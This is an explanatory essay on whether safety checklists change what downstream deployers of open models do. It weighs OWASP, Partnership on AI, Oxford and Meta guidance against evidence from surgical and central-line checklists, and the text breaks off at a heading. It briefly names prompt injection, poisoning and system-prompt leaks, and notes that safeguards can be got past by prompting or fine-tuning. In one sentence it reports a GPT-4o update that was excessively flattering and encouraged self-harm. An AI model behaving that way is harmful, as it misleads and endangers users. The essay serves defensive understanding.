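# Do safety checklists change what downstream deployers of open models do?

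## Who deploys open models, and what the checklists ask of them

A safety checklist for AI is a short list of items that a team confirms at a set point in its work, for example before it puts a chatbot in front of customers. A playbook is a longer guide to what to do in given situations, often with a checklist inside. AI companies, security organisations, universities and governments write both for downstream deployers, the people or firms that put someone else's model into use, with or without modifying it. Many deployers are small teams with no dedicated safety staff. Sending them a document costs very little, but most of the strong evidence on whether it changes what they do comes from two older fields, medicine and software security.

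How much a list could change depends on what the deployer controls, which in turn depends on how the team gets its model.

### What comes with the model, and what can get lost

A language model may have safeguards in several places. Its maker trains it to refuse certain requests, and this tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Separate programs called filters may screen the model's inputs and outputs. When a company serves a model over the internet, its staff also watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw faulty versions.

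An API wrapper is a product built on a model that another company hosts and can switch off. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) The wrapper's maker benefits from all these protections and can remove few of them. The host can also repair the model without any work by the people who build on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that its April 2025 update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. The host also sees the traffic. But a wrapper is not safe by default. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, points out that developers can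 still get past a host's safety measures by prompting, and sometimes by fine-tuning.

A self-hoster is a team that runs an open-weight model on machines it controls. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model's trained parameters. The download includes the model's trained refusals, but the team has to install any filters itself, and Casper and colleagues call filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. No outside staff watch the traffic, so only the self-hoster has a good view of what the model tells customers. Nobody can recall the model after people have downloaded it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using those copies.

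A fine-tuner, a deployer that trains an existing model further on its own data, can unintentionally remove even the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning with no harmful intent brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe off the shelf. A model card is the document that a maker publishes with a model to describe its training, uses, limits and tests. After fine-tuning, the card's safety results still describe the original model, and nobody knows how safe the modified one is unless the team tests it.

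These roles overlap. A team can both fine-tune and host a model, and a team that fine-tunes through a host's API keeps the host's monitoring but can still weaken the model's refusals. In general, deployers that depend less on a host have to do more of the work themselves, and fewer outsiders can tell whether they did it.

A checklist won't stop someone who removes a model's safeguards on purpose. At best, it can reduce "reckless use", which Partnership on AI distinguishes from such misuse and attributes to misguided or uninformed actions.

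### Four documents for deployers

The best-known security lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP, as everybody abbreviates it, is a non-profit foundation that gives away all its material. It published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM stands for large language model) in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, gives the ranking:

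1. Prompt injection: input that makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend.
2. Sensitive information disclosure.
3. Excessive agency: more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs.
4. Supply chain: compromised models, data or software from third parties.
5. Data and model poisoning.
6. Unbounded consumption: requests that run up costs or block the service.
7. Misinformation.
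8. Hidden context exposure: leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and other text that users are not meant to see.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the databases from which a model retrieves text.
10. Improper output handling: passing the model's output to other software unchecked.

These ten items are risks, and the many actions a deployer could tick off are listed under them. In the 2025 edition, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* alone had ten numbered mitigations. One begins "Only use models from verifiable sources" and goes on to signatures and file hashes (a hash, or checksum, is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file). Another calls for extensive red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail, in the uses the team has planned. A third covers encrypting models on edge devices such as phones,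 which does not matter to a team with one server. A fourth recommends anomaly detection, though the document describes the techniques as still emerging. The full document has grown from 46 pages to 122, by the count in Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It is really a playbook with the ten risks as its table of contents, though it is much shorter than OWASP's *AI Exchange*, which runs to 384 pages.

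Other people condense the list. *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10 translated for self-hosted AI* (2026), a personal blog post, turns the entries into short instructions for people who run models at home. One is to "put authentication in front of any AI endpoint before it leaves localhost", which means requiring a password or key before any other machine can reach the model. The post appeared within a day or so of the new edition and still numbers its risks in the 2025 order.

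Partnership on AI instead divides the work among the parties. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), since expanded, includes a checklist of 15 measures for openly released models, grouped under Prevent, Detect and Respond, with the responsible actors named for each. Application developers are among the main actors for six: labelling AI-generated content, safety measures for the specific use, monitoring, channels for reporting incidents, action against users who break the rules, and transparency reports. "Model adapters", its term for those who fine-tune, are a main actor only for the safety measures for the specific use. For seven others, including safety evaluation, they are secondary actors who "should consider, adapt, or support" the measure. That is little responsibility for people who can accidentally undo a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Partnership on AI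 acknowledges that use-specific measures can be "resource-intensive, especially for smaller organizations or developers", and that decentralised deployment makes it hard to ensure that anyone follows a model maker's advice.

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* comes closest to an ordinary checklist. It is written for university staff who want to download a model, and it gives about a hundred instructions under fifteen headings, arranged by stage: before download, before testing, before deployment, and afterwards. Staff should prefer the safetensors file format, which stores only data, to Python's "pickle" format, which can run hidden code when loaded. They should record the exact version, scan the files, and first run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real passwords or sensitive data. They should also keep all test prompts and results, and the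 university points them to the OWASP Top 10 for ideas about what to test. The document ends with three questions, and a "no" to any of them should pause the process. One of them is, "Is there a named owner, documented version and review date on record?" Most of the other documents have no such stopping point.

The last document is Meta's Developer Use Guide, written for teams that build on its open-weight Llama models. Meta updated the guide for Llama 4, according to the landing page, which is still titled *Responsible Use Guide*. Meta lists it on its developer site beside its newer Muse models. The guide's approach has changed little since the *Responsible Use Guide* of July 2024, in which Meta described Llama as one part of a larger system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". In a passage of the Llama 4 model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a tracker of company policies, Meta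 describes its models as "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and names filters that developers should add.

The companion page, Meta's *Developer use guide resources*, divides the work into stages. The developer first writes a content policy that defines what the product may produce, perhaps starting from a standard list of 13 harm areas that runs from violent crime to defamation. The developer then prepares training data, fine-tunes the model, and evaluates it, for which Meta recommends public benchmarks. Next, the developer adds safeguards: Llama Guard to screen content, Prompt Guard to catch injected instructions, and Code Shield to catch insecure code. Meta also recommends "creating your own model card if you are building a custom LLM". This is a sensible plan for a company with a policy team, but a team of two would need to turn most of it into tasks before starting.

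### A minute, a test or a judgement

The items in these documents differ greatly in how much work they take. Some are quick checks, such as whether the file is in safetensors format, whether its hash matches the published one, whether the endpoint requires a key, and whether there is a named owner. Someone who knows the system can answer each in about a minute, and a second person can verify the answer later.

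Other items need a test, because nobody can tell by looking whether a fine-tuned model still refuses the requests it should, or whether it will repeat a customer's address to a stranger. The University of Oxford asks for a defined set of test prompts and explicitly rules out ad hoc testing. Writing the prompts takes time, and a team has to run them again whenever the model changes.

The remaining items require judgement. A deployer has to decide which suppliers to trust, whether an assistant needs the power to issue refunds, and what a content policy should forbid in a particular trade and country. Two competent people may disagree on these questions, and a tick beside such an item is little evidence of how carefully anyone considered it.

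The quick items mostly protect the deployer's own machines and accounts from malicious files, intruders and unexpectedly large bills. Items about how the model affects customers mostly require a test or a judgement, because they cover problems such as false answers, responses to requests the model used to refuse, and actions it should not have taken. A team that does the quick items first and then runs out of time will have learned almost nothing about how its chatbot behaves, though it will have secured its server.

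### From the list to the result

A checklist reduces harm only if several things happen in order. The deployer must hear of it, then start using it (uptake). People must carry out the items as intended instead of merely ticking them (fidelity). As a result, the team must change its practice, doing something it would not have done anyway, and that change must reduce harm.

Some deployers drop out at each step between hearing of a checklist and carrying it out. If half of all deployers hear of a checklist, half of those adopt it, and half of those carry it out properly, one in eight uses it as intended. Some of those deployers would have done the same things without the checklist.

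Most studies measure one or two of these links, and a good result at one does not imply a good result at the next. OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads of the new Top 10 within 48 hours, which is evidence only about the first link. Surveys can show who says they use a list, observers can judge how faithfully people follow it, and internet scans can show whether servers have passwords. A hospital's death rate is evidence about the final link, but it does not show what happened at the links in between.

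OWASP's own data give some reason to doubt that the items on a checklist are the ones that matter for preventing harm. For the 2026 edition, Invicti explains, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, while misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents.

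Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count of prompt injections: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if victims seldom reported it to a vulnerability database. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing teams that defend against injection with similar teams that don't, and a tally of incidents doesn't include that comparison.

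### Control groups, odds ratios and confidence intervals

A control group is missing there, meaning people who do not get the checklist but are otherwise as similar as possible to those who do. An invented example shows what it adds. Researchers randomly give a checklist to 100 of 200 small self-hosters. At the start, 40 people in each group have a model endpoint that anyone on the internet can use without a password. The researchers check again three months later.

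| Group | Endpoint open | Endpoint protected | Odds of an open endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 15 | 85 | 15/85 = 0.18 |
| Control | 30 | 70 | 30/70 = 0.43 |

The control group also dropped, from 40 to 30, perhaps because a software update switched passwords on by default. The checklist therefore accounts only for the difference between 30 and 15, not for the whole drop from 40 to 15 in the group that received it.

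Researchers often express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happened divided by the number in which it did not, and the odds ratio is the odds with the checklist divided by the odds without it. Here that is 0.18/0.43, or about 0.41. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, a ratio below 1 means the event was rarer with the checklist, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common, which is good if the event is desirable, such as a completed check. The risk itself halved, from 30 per cent to 15, so an odds ratio of 0.41 does not mean that the risk fell to 41 per cent of what it was. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks when events are rare, but the two differ more when events are common.

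Chance could produce some gap even if the checklist did nothing, because two randomly assigned groups are never identical. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. For these figures, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.83. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true ratio. This interval is entirely below 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. With 20 teams in each group and the same proportions, 3 open endpoints against 6, the odds ratio would still be 0.41, but the interval would run from 0.09 to 1.95, and the study could not rule out that the checklist made things worse.

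### Two people and ten items

Consider a team that is both fine-tuner and self-hoster. Two people take an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each and so small enough for a single good graphics card. They fine-tune it on old customer-support messages and run it on a server of their own, where it answers customers' questions and can look up orders. Neither has worked in safety or security. They have a list of ten items, which draws on the four documents:

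1. We downloaded the model from its original publisher, in safetensors format, and the checksum matches.
2. We have written down the exact version of the model and of the software that runs it, and neither updates by itself.
3. We have searched the training messages for names, addresses and payment details, and removed them.
4. After each round of fine-tuning we ran our saved test prompts, including harmful requests and attempts at prompt injection, on the original model and on ours, and compared the answers.
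5. A filter screens what customers send and what the model replies, and it is switched on.
6. Nobody can reach the model's endpoint without a key.
7. The model has only the tools it needs, and a person approves every refund and every change to an account.
8. Each customer has a limit on requests, and the whole service has a spending cap.
9. We have written down which questions the assistant must not answer and must pass to a person.
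10. One of us, by name, reads the logs and complaints, and we have a review date and a way back to the previous version.

Six of these items (1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 10) take a minute each to confirm once the underlying work is done. Items 3 and 4 need a test, and items 7 and 9 need judgement. Only item 4 would show whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, and it is probably the most tedious of the ten because it must be repeated for every new version. An outsider could check item 6 with a scanner and, with patience, learn something about items 5, 7, 8 and 9 by talking to the assistant. The evidence for the other five, including item 4, exists only on the pair's own machines.

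## Hospital results before and after a checklist was introduced

Hospitals record deaths and infections even when no one is studying a checklist, so medicine has far more evidence than software about whether changes in practice reduce harm. The simplest studies compare a hospital's figures from before and after a checklist was introduced. The best-known results in favour of checklists and the best-known result against them all come from such comparisons.

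### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, and the surgical team goes through them aloud in three pauses, which Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, set out in full:

- Sign in, before the anaesthetic. A nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, consent and procedure, and that someone has marked the place to be cut. They check that the oxygen monitor works, that everyone knows of any allergies, and that the team is ready for a difficult airway or heavy bleeding.
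- Time out, before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role. The team confirms the patient and the procedure again, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each mention what might go wrong. They confirm that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if needed, and that the right scans are on display.
- Sign out, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms aloud that no needle, sponge or instrument is missing and that specimens carry the right name. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

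Most items on the surgical checklist take seconds to confirm, like the checksum and the endpoint key on an AI team's list. None takes as long as testing a fine-tuned model's refusals. The surgical checklist also includes pauses that make the operating team talk. The team may include people who have never met, each of whom knows something the others don't, whereas a two-person company hardly needs such prompting.

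### Eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania, between October 2007 and September 2008. Each hospital chose one to four operating rooms and employed a full-time data collector. The researchers excluded heart surgery and followed 3,733 patients aged 16 or over before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, until they left hospital or for 30 days, whichever came first. Between these two phases, a local leader at each hospital learned where its practice was weak and introduced the checklist through lectures, written material or direct guidance. Introducing it took between a week and a month.

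Deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of patients to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0 per cent to 7.0. The P value for deaths was 0.003, meaning that if nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a thousand. But the number of deaths was small, about 58 before and 31 after across the eight sites, as calculated from the percentages. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9 per cent to 0.6, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.18).

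Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 per cent to 57 per cent. At one hospital in a poorer country, staff gave antibiotics at the right time to 30 per cent of patients before the checklist and 96 per cent after it. Wound infections there fell from 20.5 per cent to 3.6 per cent. A working checklist should produce this pattern, in which staff start doing something they had often left out and the harm it prevents becomes rarer.

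At another hospital, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, which is harder to explain because staff carried out all six measures for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The new briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but every team knew about the project.

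### A whole province

The list spread quickly after this. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this policy to study nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery. They asked each hospital when it had started using a checklist, then examined its records for two three-month periods, one ending three months before that date and the other beginning three months after it.

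The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. After adjustment for patients' age, health and type of surgery, the risk of death within 30 days or before leaving hospital was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The complication rate changed little, from 3.86 per cent to 3.82 per cent. No hospital had a significant change in mortality.

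The result surprised many people, and the checklist's defenders replied within weeks. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had helped to develop the checklist, made the main arguments in *When checklists work and when they don’t* (2014). He wrote that the study was too small to detect a fall in deaths of the size it had measured. The Health Care Blog's *Why Bad Research Makes It into Good Medical Journals* (2014) supports this claim with a calculation, though it describes the claim as hard to accept at first for a study of more than 200,000 operations.

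Gawande has a point, because deaths were so rare. If the checklist truly cut the risk of death from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a study of this size would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect. (This rough calculation treats every patient as independent.) But it would have had about an 86 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent reduction, and would almost certainly have detected a halving. The Ontario data are therefore consistent with a small benefit, but very hard to reconcile with the larger one in the eight hospitals, at least for checklists as Ontario used them.

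Bryce Taylor, Jason Leitch and two colleagues raised a related objection in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* (2014). Most operations in the data were day surgery, which hardly anyone dies from, and these might mask a benefit in riskier operations. Urbach and colleagues had reported the riskier groups separately. Deaths among patients admitted to hospital fell from 1.71 per cent to 1.58, and among emergency patients from 4.51 per cent to 4.12. Neither fall was significant, and the relative falls of 8 and 9 per cent were about the same as in the whole sample, so including day surgery was not masking much of a benefit.

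Taylor and colleagues also misread the P value of 0.07 for deaths as 93 per cent confidence that 70 people had died because no checklist was used. A P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the checklist had no effect. It doesn't give the probability that the checklist had an effect, or show what caused the gap. When Urbach and colleagues also adjusted for the income of patients' neighbourhoods, the P value rose to 0.13.

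A better objection is that the follow-up was short, covering only the fourth to sixth months after each hospital's start date. Gawande pointed to a programme in US Veterans Administration hospitals, where deaths took three months to begin falling and then fell every quarter for a year. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, but they could not have detected an improvement that took several years.

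The defenders' strongest complaint is that nobody knew whether surgical teams were using the list. Ontario's hospitals reported compliance of 98 per cent or more after June 2010, and nobody audited those reports. Gawande compared this to a drug trial in which the researchers don't know whether patients took the drug. In the editorial printed with the study, Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, also doubted the figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 ran an educational programme or special effort when they introduced the list, but the province did not require formal team training.

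This may well explain the result, but it is discouraging for anyone who publishes checklists for AI deployers. A self-hoster who downloads the OWASP Top 10 has no visit from its writers, no local leader and no data collector. Ontario's hospitals at least had a ministry asking for numbers. If a checklist needs a supported programme to save lives, Ontario's results are the better guide to what happens when a checklist is published without one.

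Urbach and colleagues answered their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They pointed out that they had used the same before-and-after method as the favourable studies, but that few critics considered that the checklist itself might have little effect. Hospitals in North America had long required several of its items, such as marking the surgical site, so reminding staff of them made less difference there. They also found it implausible that the checklist could halve deaths, because that was more than its items could achieve together.

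### Scotland, with more support and a longer record

Scotland introduced the same checklist from 2008 as part of a national patient safety programme. Clinicians promoted it in every hospital, and staff monitored its introduction. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) reported a 36.6 per cent relative fall in surgical mortality associated with the checklist. Its authors include Gawande and Leitch, the Scottish government's clinical director for healthcare quality, so several of the people assessing the policy had promoted it.

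Their study still has two advantages over the one in Ontario. It covers years instead of months, so it can show whether deaths were already falling before the programme. In Gawande's earlier account of the Scottish figures, death rates were flat for the three years beforehand and then fell by about 0.06 percentage points a year. The researchers also looked at patients who had no operation and found no such improvement. If Scottish hospitals had been getting better at everything, those patients should have benefited too.

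That comparison cannot rule out other improvements within surgery. The checklist was introduced as part of a larger safety programme, and better surgical technique or care after operations would have helped only the surgical patients. The Scottish result is good evidence that the programme as a whole was associated with fewer deaths, but it is much less clear how much the 19-item checklist contributed.

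### Central lines in Michigan and England

The other famous medical checklist is for central lines, tubes that doctors place in a large vein near the heart. Germs can enter the blood along the tube. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing lines patients no longer needed.

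The usual measure is infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. Among the 103 units that reported data, the median rate fell from 2.7 to 0 within three months of the start. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by months 16 to 18. The fall in the mean is more impressive, because a typical unit had recorded only two infections in its baseline period and could easily have a quarter with none. The reduction was estimated at 66 per cent using a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

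The checklist was one part of a larger effort. Each unit named a doctor and a nurse as team leaders, who joined conference calls every other week. Staff put all the supplies on one cart, could stop a colleague who skipped a step, and received regular reports of their own infection rates. The researchers wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. When the project began, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits, and six weeks after the letter, 56 stocked it. The units also introduced a daily goals sheet, a programme against pneumonia and another to improve safety culture. Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of these parts, and they did not observe whether staff followed the five practices.

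Of the 103 units, 48 provided no baseline figures, most of them because they started immediately. When the researchers used only the 53 units with complete records, the fall was even larger. They had no figures from Michigan units that did not take part, but the participating units had 85 per cent of the state's intensive care beds. Pronovost and colleagues report no similar fall outside Michigan in the same period, which is perhaps their best argument against a general trend.

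England tried to repeat the success between 2009 and 2011 with the Matching Michigan programme. Units joined in stages, so those still waiting could serve as a control group. Infections fell by more than 60 per cent, which Julian Bion, the programme's clinical lead, called "a very impressive result" in Infection Control Today. But infections also fell significantly in the units that had not yet joined, according to a summary of the study on PSNet, the US government's patient safety site. Bion and his co-authors concluded in *Matching Michigan* (2013) that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement across the health system.

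Without the waiting units as a comparison, England's results would have looked like a repeat of Michigan's. Bion said that no national data existed before the programme, so nobody could have checked the earlier trend. Researchers who visited intensive care units for *Explaining Matching Michigan* found that staff widely used the recommended practices, even in two units outside the programme. The way units counted infections may also have changed. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a 2025 paper on the surveillance system that England set up afterwards, notes that units had varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

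Chlorhexidine may still prevent infections despite these results. A programme to promote an effective practice can add little if people have already adopted it. Similarly, an AI checklist item for putting a key on the endpoint could add little if the team's hosting software already requires one.

### How a trend can pass for an effect

An existing trend can make an ineffective checklist look effective. Suppose a group of hospitals performs 10,000 operations every six months, and its death rate is falling steadily because of better anaesthetics and nursing. After the third six-month period, the hospitals introduce a checklist that has no effect.

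| Half-year | Checklist in use | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 200 | 2.0% |
| 2 | No | 180 | 1.8% |
| 3 | No | 160 | 1.6% |
| 4 | Yes | 140 | 1.4% |
| 5 | Yes | 120 | 1.2% |
| 6 | Yes | 100 | 1.0% |

A before-and-after study compares the totals from each half of the table, which are 540 deaths in 30,000 operations without the checklist and 360 in 30,000 with it. The death rate fell by a third, from 1.8 per cent to 1.2 per cent (odds ratio 0.66, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.76). Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference, but the checklist had no effect. Including more patients would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

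Extending the earlier trend shows the mistake. The death rate was already falling by 0.2 percentage points every half-year, so the expected rates without a checklist were 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 per cent, the same as the observed rates. If the last three rates had instead been 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 per cent, the simple comparison would show the death rate halving, from an average of 1.8 per cent to 0.9. The checklist's contribution would be only the drop from the expected average of 1.2 per cent to 0.9, or a quarter. The earlier trend might not have continued, so it also helps to compare with similar hospitals that didn't use the checklist.

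Haynes and colleagues knew that an existing trend could be mistaken for an effect of the checklist. They kept their study under a year and argued that no ordinary trend would produce such a large change so quickly. They also noted that deaths and complications had not changed substantially in a large group of American hospitals during 2007. These arguments are reasonable, and a trend alone is unlikely to have cut deaths by nearly half in that time.

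It may have contributed, though. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later study of much longer records from Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight. Deaths within 90 days were 4 per cent among 9,475 patients in the 18 months before the list and 3 per cent among 10,589 patients afterwards, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.40). Patients in the later group spent an average of one more day alive and out of hospital. But results in Auckland improved throughout 2004 to 2013, before and after the hospital introduced the list.

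In Ontario, by contrast, a trend toward safer surgery would have made the checklist look more effective than it was. The midpoints of the periods before and after its introduction were nine months apart, so any such improvement over that time would account for part of the small fall in deaths. Urbach and colleagues made this point themselves.

An AI deployer would find it even harder to separate a checklist's effect from other changes over time. In the three months after the two-person team from the previous section adopts its list, it may switch to a newer base model, update its serving software and get a different mix of customers, any of which could change the number of bad answers. Teams also tend to adopt a checklist just after something has gone wrong. A more ordinary month is likely to follow an unusually bad one even without a checklist, but people will credit the checklist for the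 improvement.

### Who gets into the study

The choice of hospitals can also create an effect. Haynes and colleagues required each of their eight sites to have a local project leader and the support of hospital management. Hospitals that meet these conditions are probably good at improving things in general, so the result may not carry over to a hospital that adopts the checklist because a ministry requires it.

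South Carolina ran a voluntary checklist programme with coaching and team training. In a 2019 debate in the medical journal *BMJ*, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Haynes and Gawande pointed out that hospitals that completed the programme had 22 per cent fewer deaths after inpatient surgery. Their opponents, Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick, replied that it had no overall effect on mortality in the state. Hospitals with the staff and the will to finish a long programme might have improved without it. Haynes and Gawande accepted that checklist studies may partly identify "improvers", but argued that even motivated teams need tools.

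Patients can differ in the same way. Urbach and Dimick noted that in a Dutch hospital, the odds of dying were less than half as high among patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist, although mortality across the hospital had not fallen significantly. Staff are more likely to skip items in an emergency, and emergency patients are more likely to die. A completed checklist may therefore be a sign that the operation was calm and planned. Similarly, if a survey found fewer incidents at AI companies with completed checklists, the difference might mostly reflect which companies had time to fill them in.

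Publication bias can also make checklists look more effective than they are. Among the 101 Ontario hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals, some in each direction. If each hospital had run its own study, the six that improved would probably have published papers, but the three that got worse might not have.

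### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, found three that dealt specifically with the WHO checklist. In all three, deaths and complications were less common with the checklist. The estimates for deaths are similar, with an odds ratio of 0.75 in one and a risk ratio (the risk with the checklist divided by the risk without it) of 0.77 in the other two. The estimates for complications range from 0.56 to 0.73.

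González Mariño then graded the three reviews with AMSTAR 2, a standard tool for judging the quality of reviews, and rated confidence in all of them "critically low". They had weaknesses in how they combined results and dealt with unpublished studies. The grade measures only the quality of the reviews, so the checklist may still work. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and if existing trends make the checklist look better than it is across studies, averaging their results will not remove the error. In the review with the odds ratio of 0.75, results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular kind of hospital.

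Qaiser and colleagues counted studies and found that 12 of 13 reported lower mortality with the checklist. This method gives an Iranian study of 294 patients the same weight as a study of 215,000 operations in Ontario. It also counts any fall in mortality, whether or not the checklist caused it.

A reduction in deaths of about a quarter is believable for hospitals that introduce the checklist with training and support, but it is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. It lies outside the confidence interval from Ontario. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues called for trials that randomly assign checklists to hospitals or departments, which would address both trends and the choice of hospitals. González Mariño considers such trials inadvisable now that so many countries use the list. Researchers could still run them on AI checklists, which are newer.

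## Randomised trials of checklists at work

Randomised trials of checklists usually assign whole departments or hospitals, called clusters, instead of individual patients, because a nurse who has learned the list for one operation will still remember it during the next. A trial with thousands of patients but few clusters is less precise than it looks, since patients in one department are treated by the same staff with the same habits.

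### Five surgical specialties, one at a time

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, tested a 20-item Norwegian version of the surgical checklist at two hospitals in 2009 and 2010. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every cluster eventually gets the checklist, in random order. The clusters were five surgical specialties, three at a large teaching hospital and two at a smaller one. All five worked without the checklist for three months, then adopted it one at a time, at intervals of three to four weeks.

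| Specialty | First 3 months | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Last 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heart and chest | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain and nerve | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Urology | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

During step 2, two specialties used the checklist and three did not. If complications fell in all five at that point, the checklist would be an unlikely cause. It would be a much better explanation if complications fell in each specialty soon after that specialty started using it. The design suits hospitals that want everyone to have the checklist eventually but cannot train everyone at once. Its weakness is that most operations without the checklist come early and most with it come late, so researchers still have to adjust for time.

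*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) describes the support that surgical teams received. After the teams attended standard lectures, project team members advised them in the operating rooms. The project team also met with them two weeks and two months after the start to discuss how well they were using the checklist, and put up posters outside the operating rooms with the latest compliance rates.

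Practice improved moderately. In the three specialties with suitable records, staff gave antibiotics before the first cut in 63.1 per cent of operations, up from 54.5, and used warm-air blankets in 42.4 per cent, up from 35.3. Across all five specialties, the complication rate fell from 19.9 per cent to 12.4. The death rate fell from 1.6 per cent to 1.0, but chance could explain that difference (P = 0.15), and nearly all of the fall came from the smaller hospital.

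Haugen and colleagues gave more prominence to a lower complication rate, 11.5 per cent, which covers only operations in which staff completed all three parts of the checklist. They left out 820 operations with an incomplete checklist or none, in which the complication rate was about 15 per cent, calculated from the published percentages. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the exclusion as a likely source of bias.

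The 2019 paper supports that criticism. In the 256 operations where staff used no part of the list, they gave antibiotics before the first cut 46.1 per cent of the time, less often than before the checklist existed. Skipping a checklist should not make staff worse than they were without one, so these were probably different kinds of operations, such as hurried ones.

The rate of 12.4 per cent avoids this problem, and most of the improvement remains. But the researchers adjusted for time, age and type of surgery only in the operations with a complete list. In that analysis, the odds of a complication were half as high with the checklist (odds ratio 0.50, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71, inverted from the published figures). The interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers did not allow for patients in the same specialty being similar, and there were only five specialties.

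This is still stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, and it favours the checklist. The same review describes a smaller trial in India that randomly assigned 700 individual patients. Deaths and bleeding were less common with the checklist, but the overall complication rate was no lower.

### Better practice, the same number of deaths

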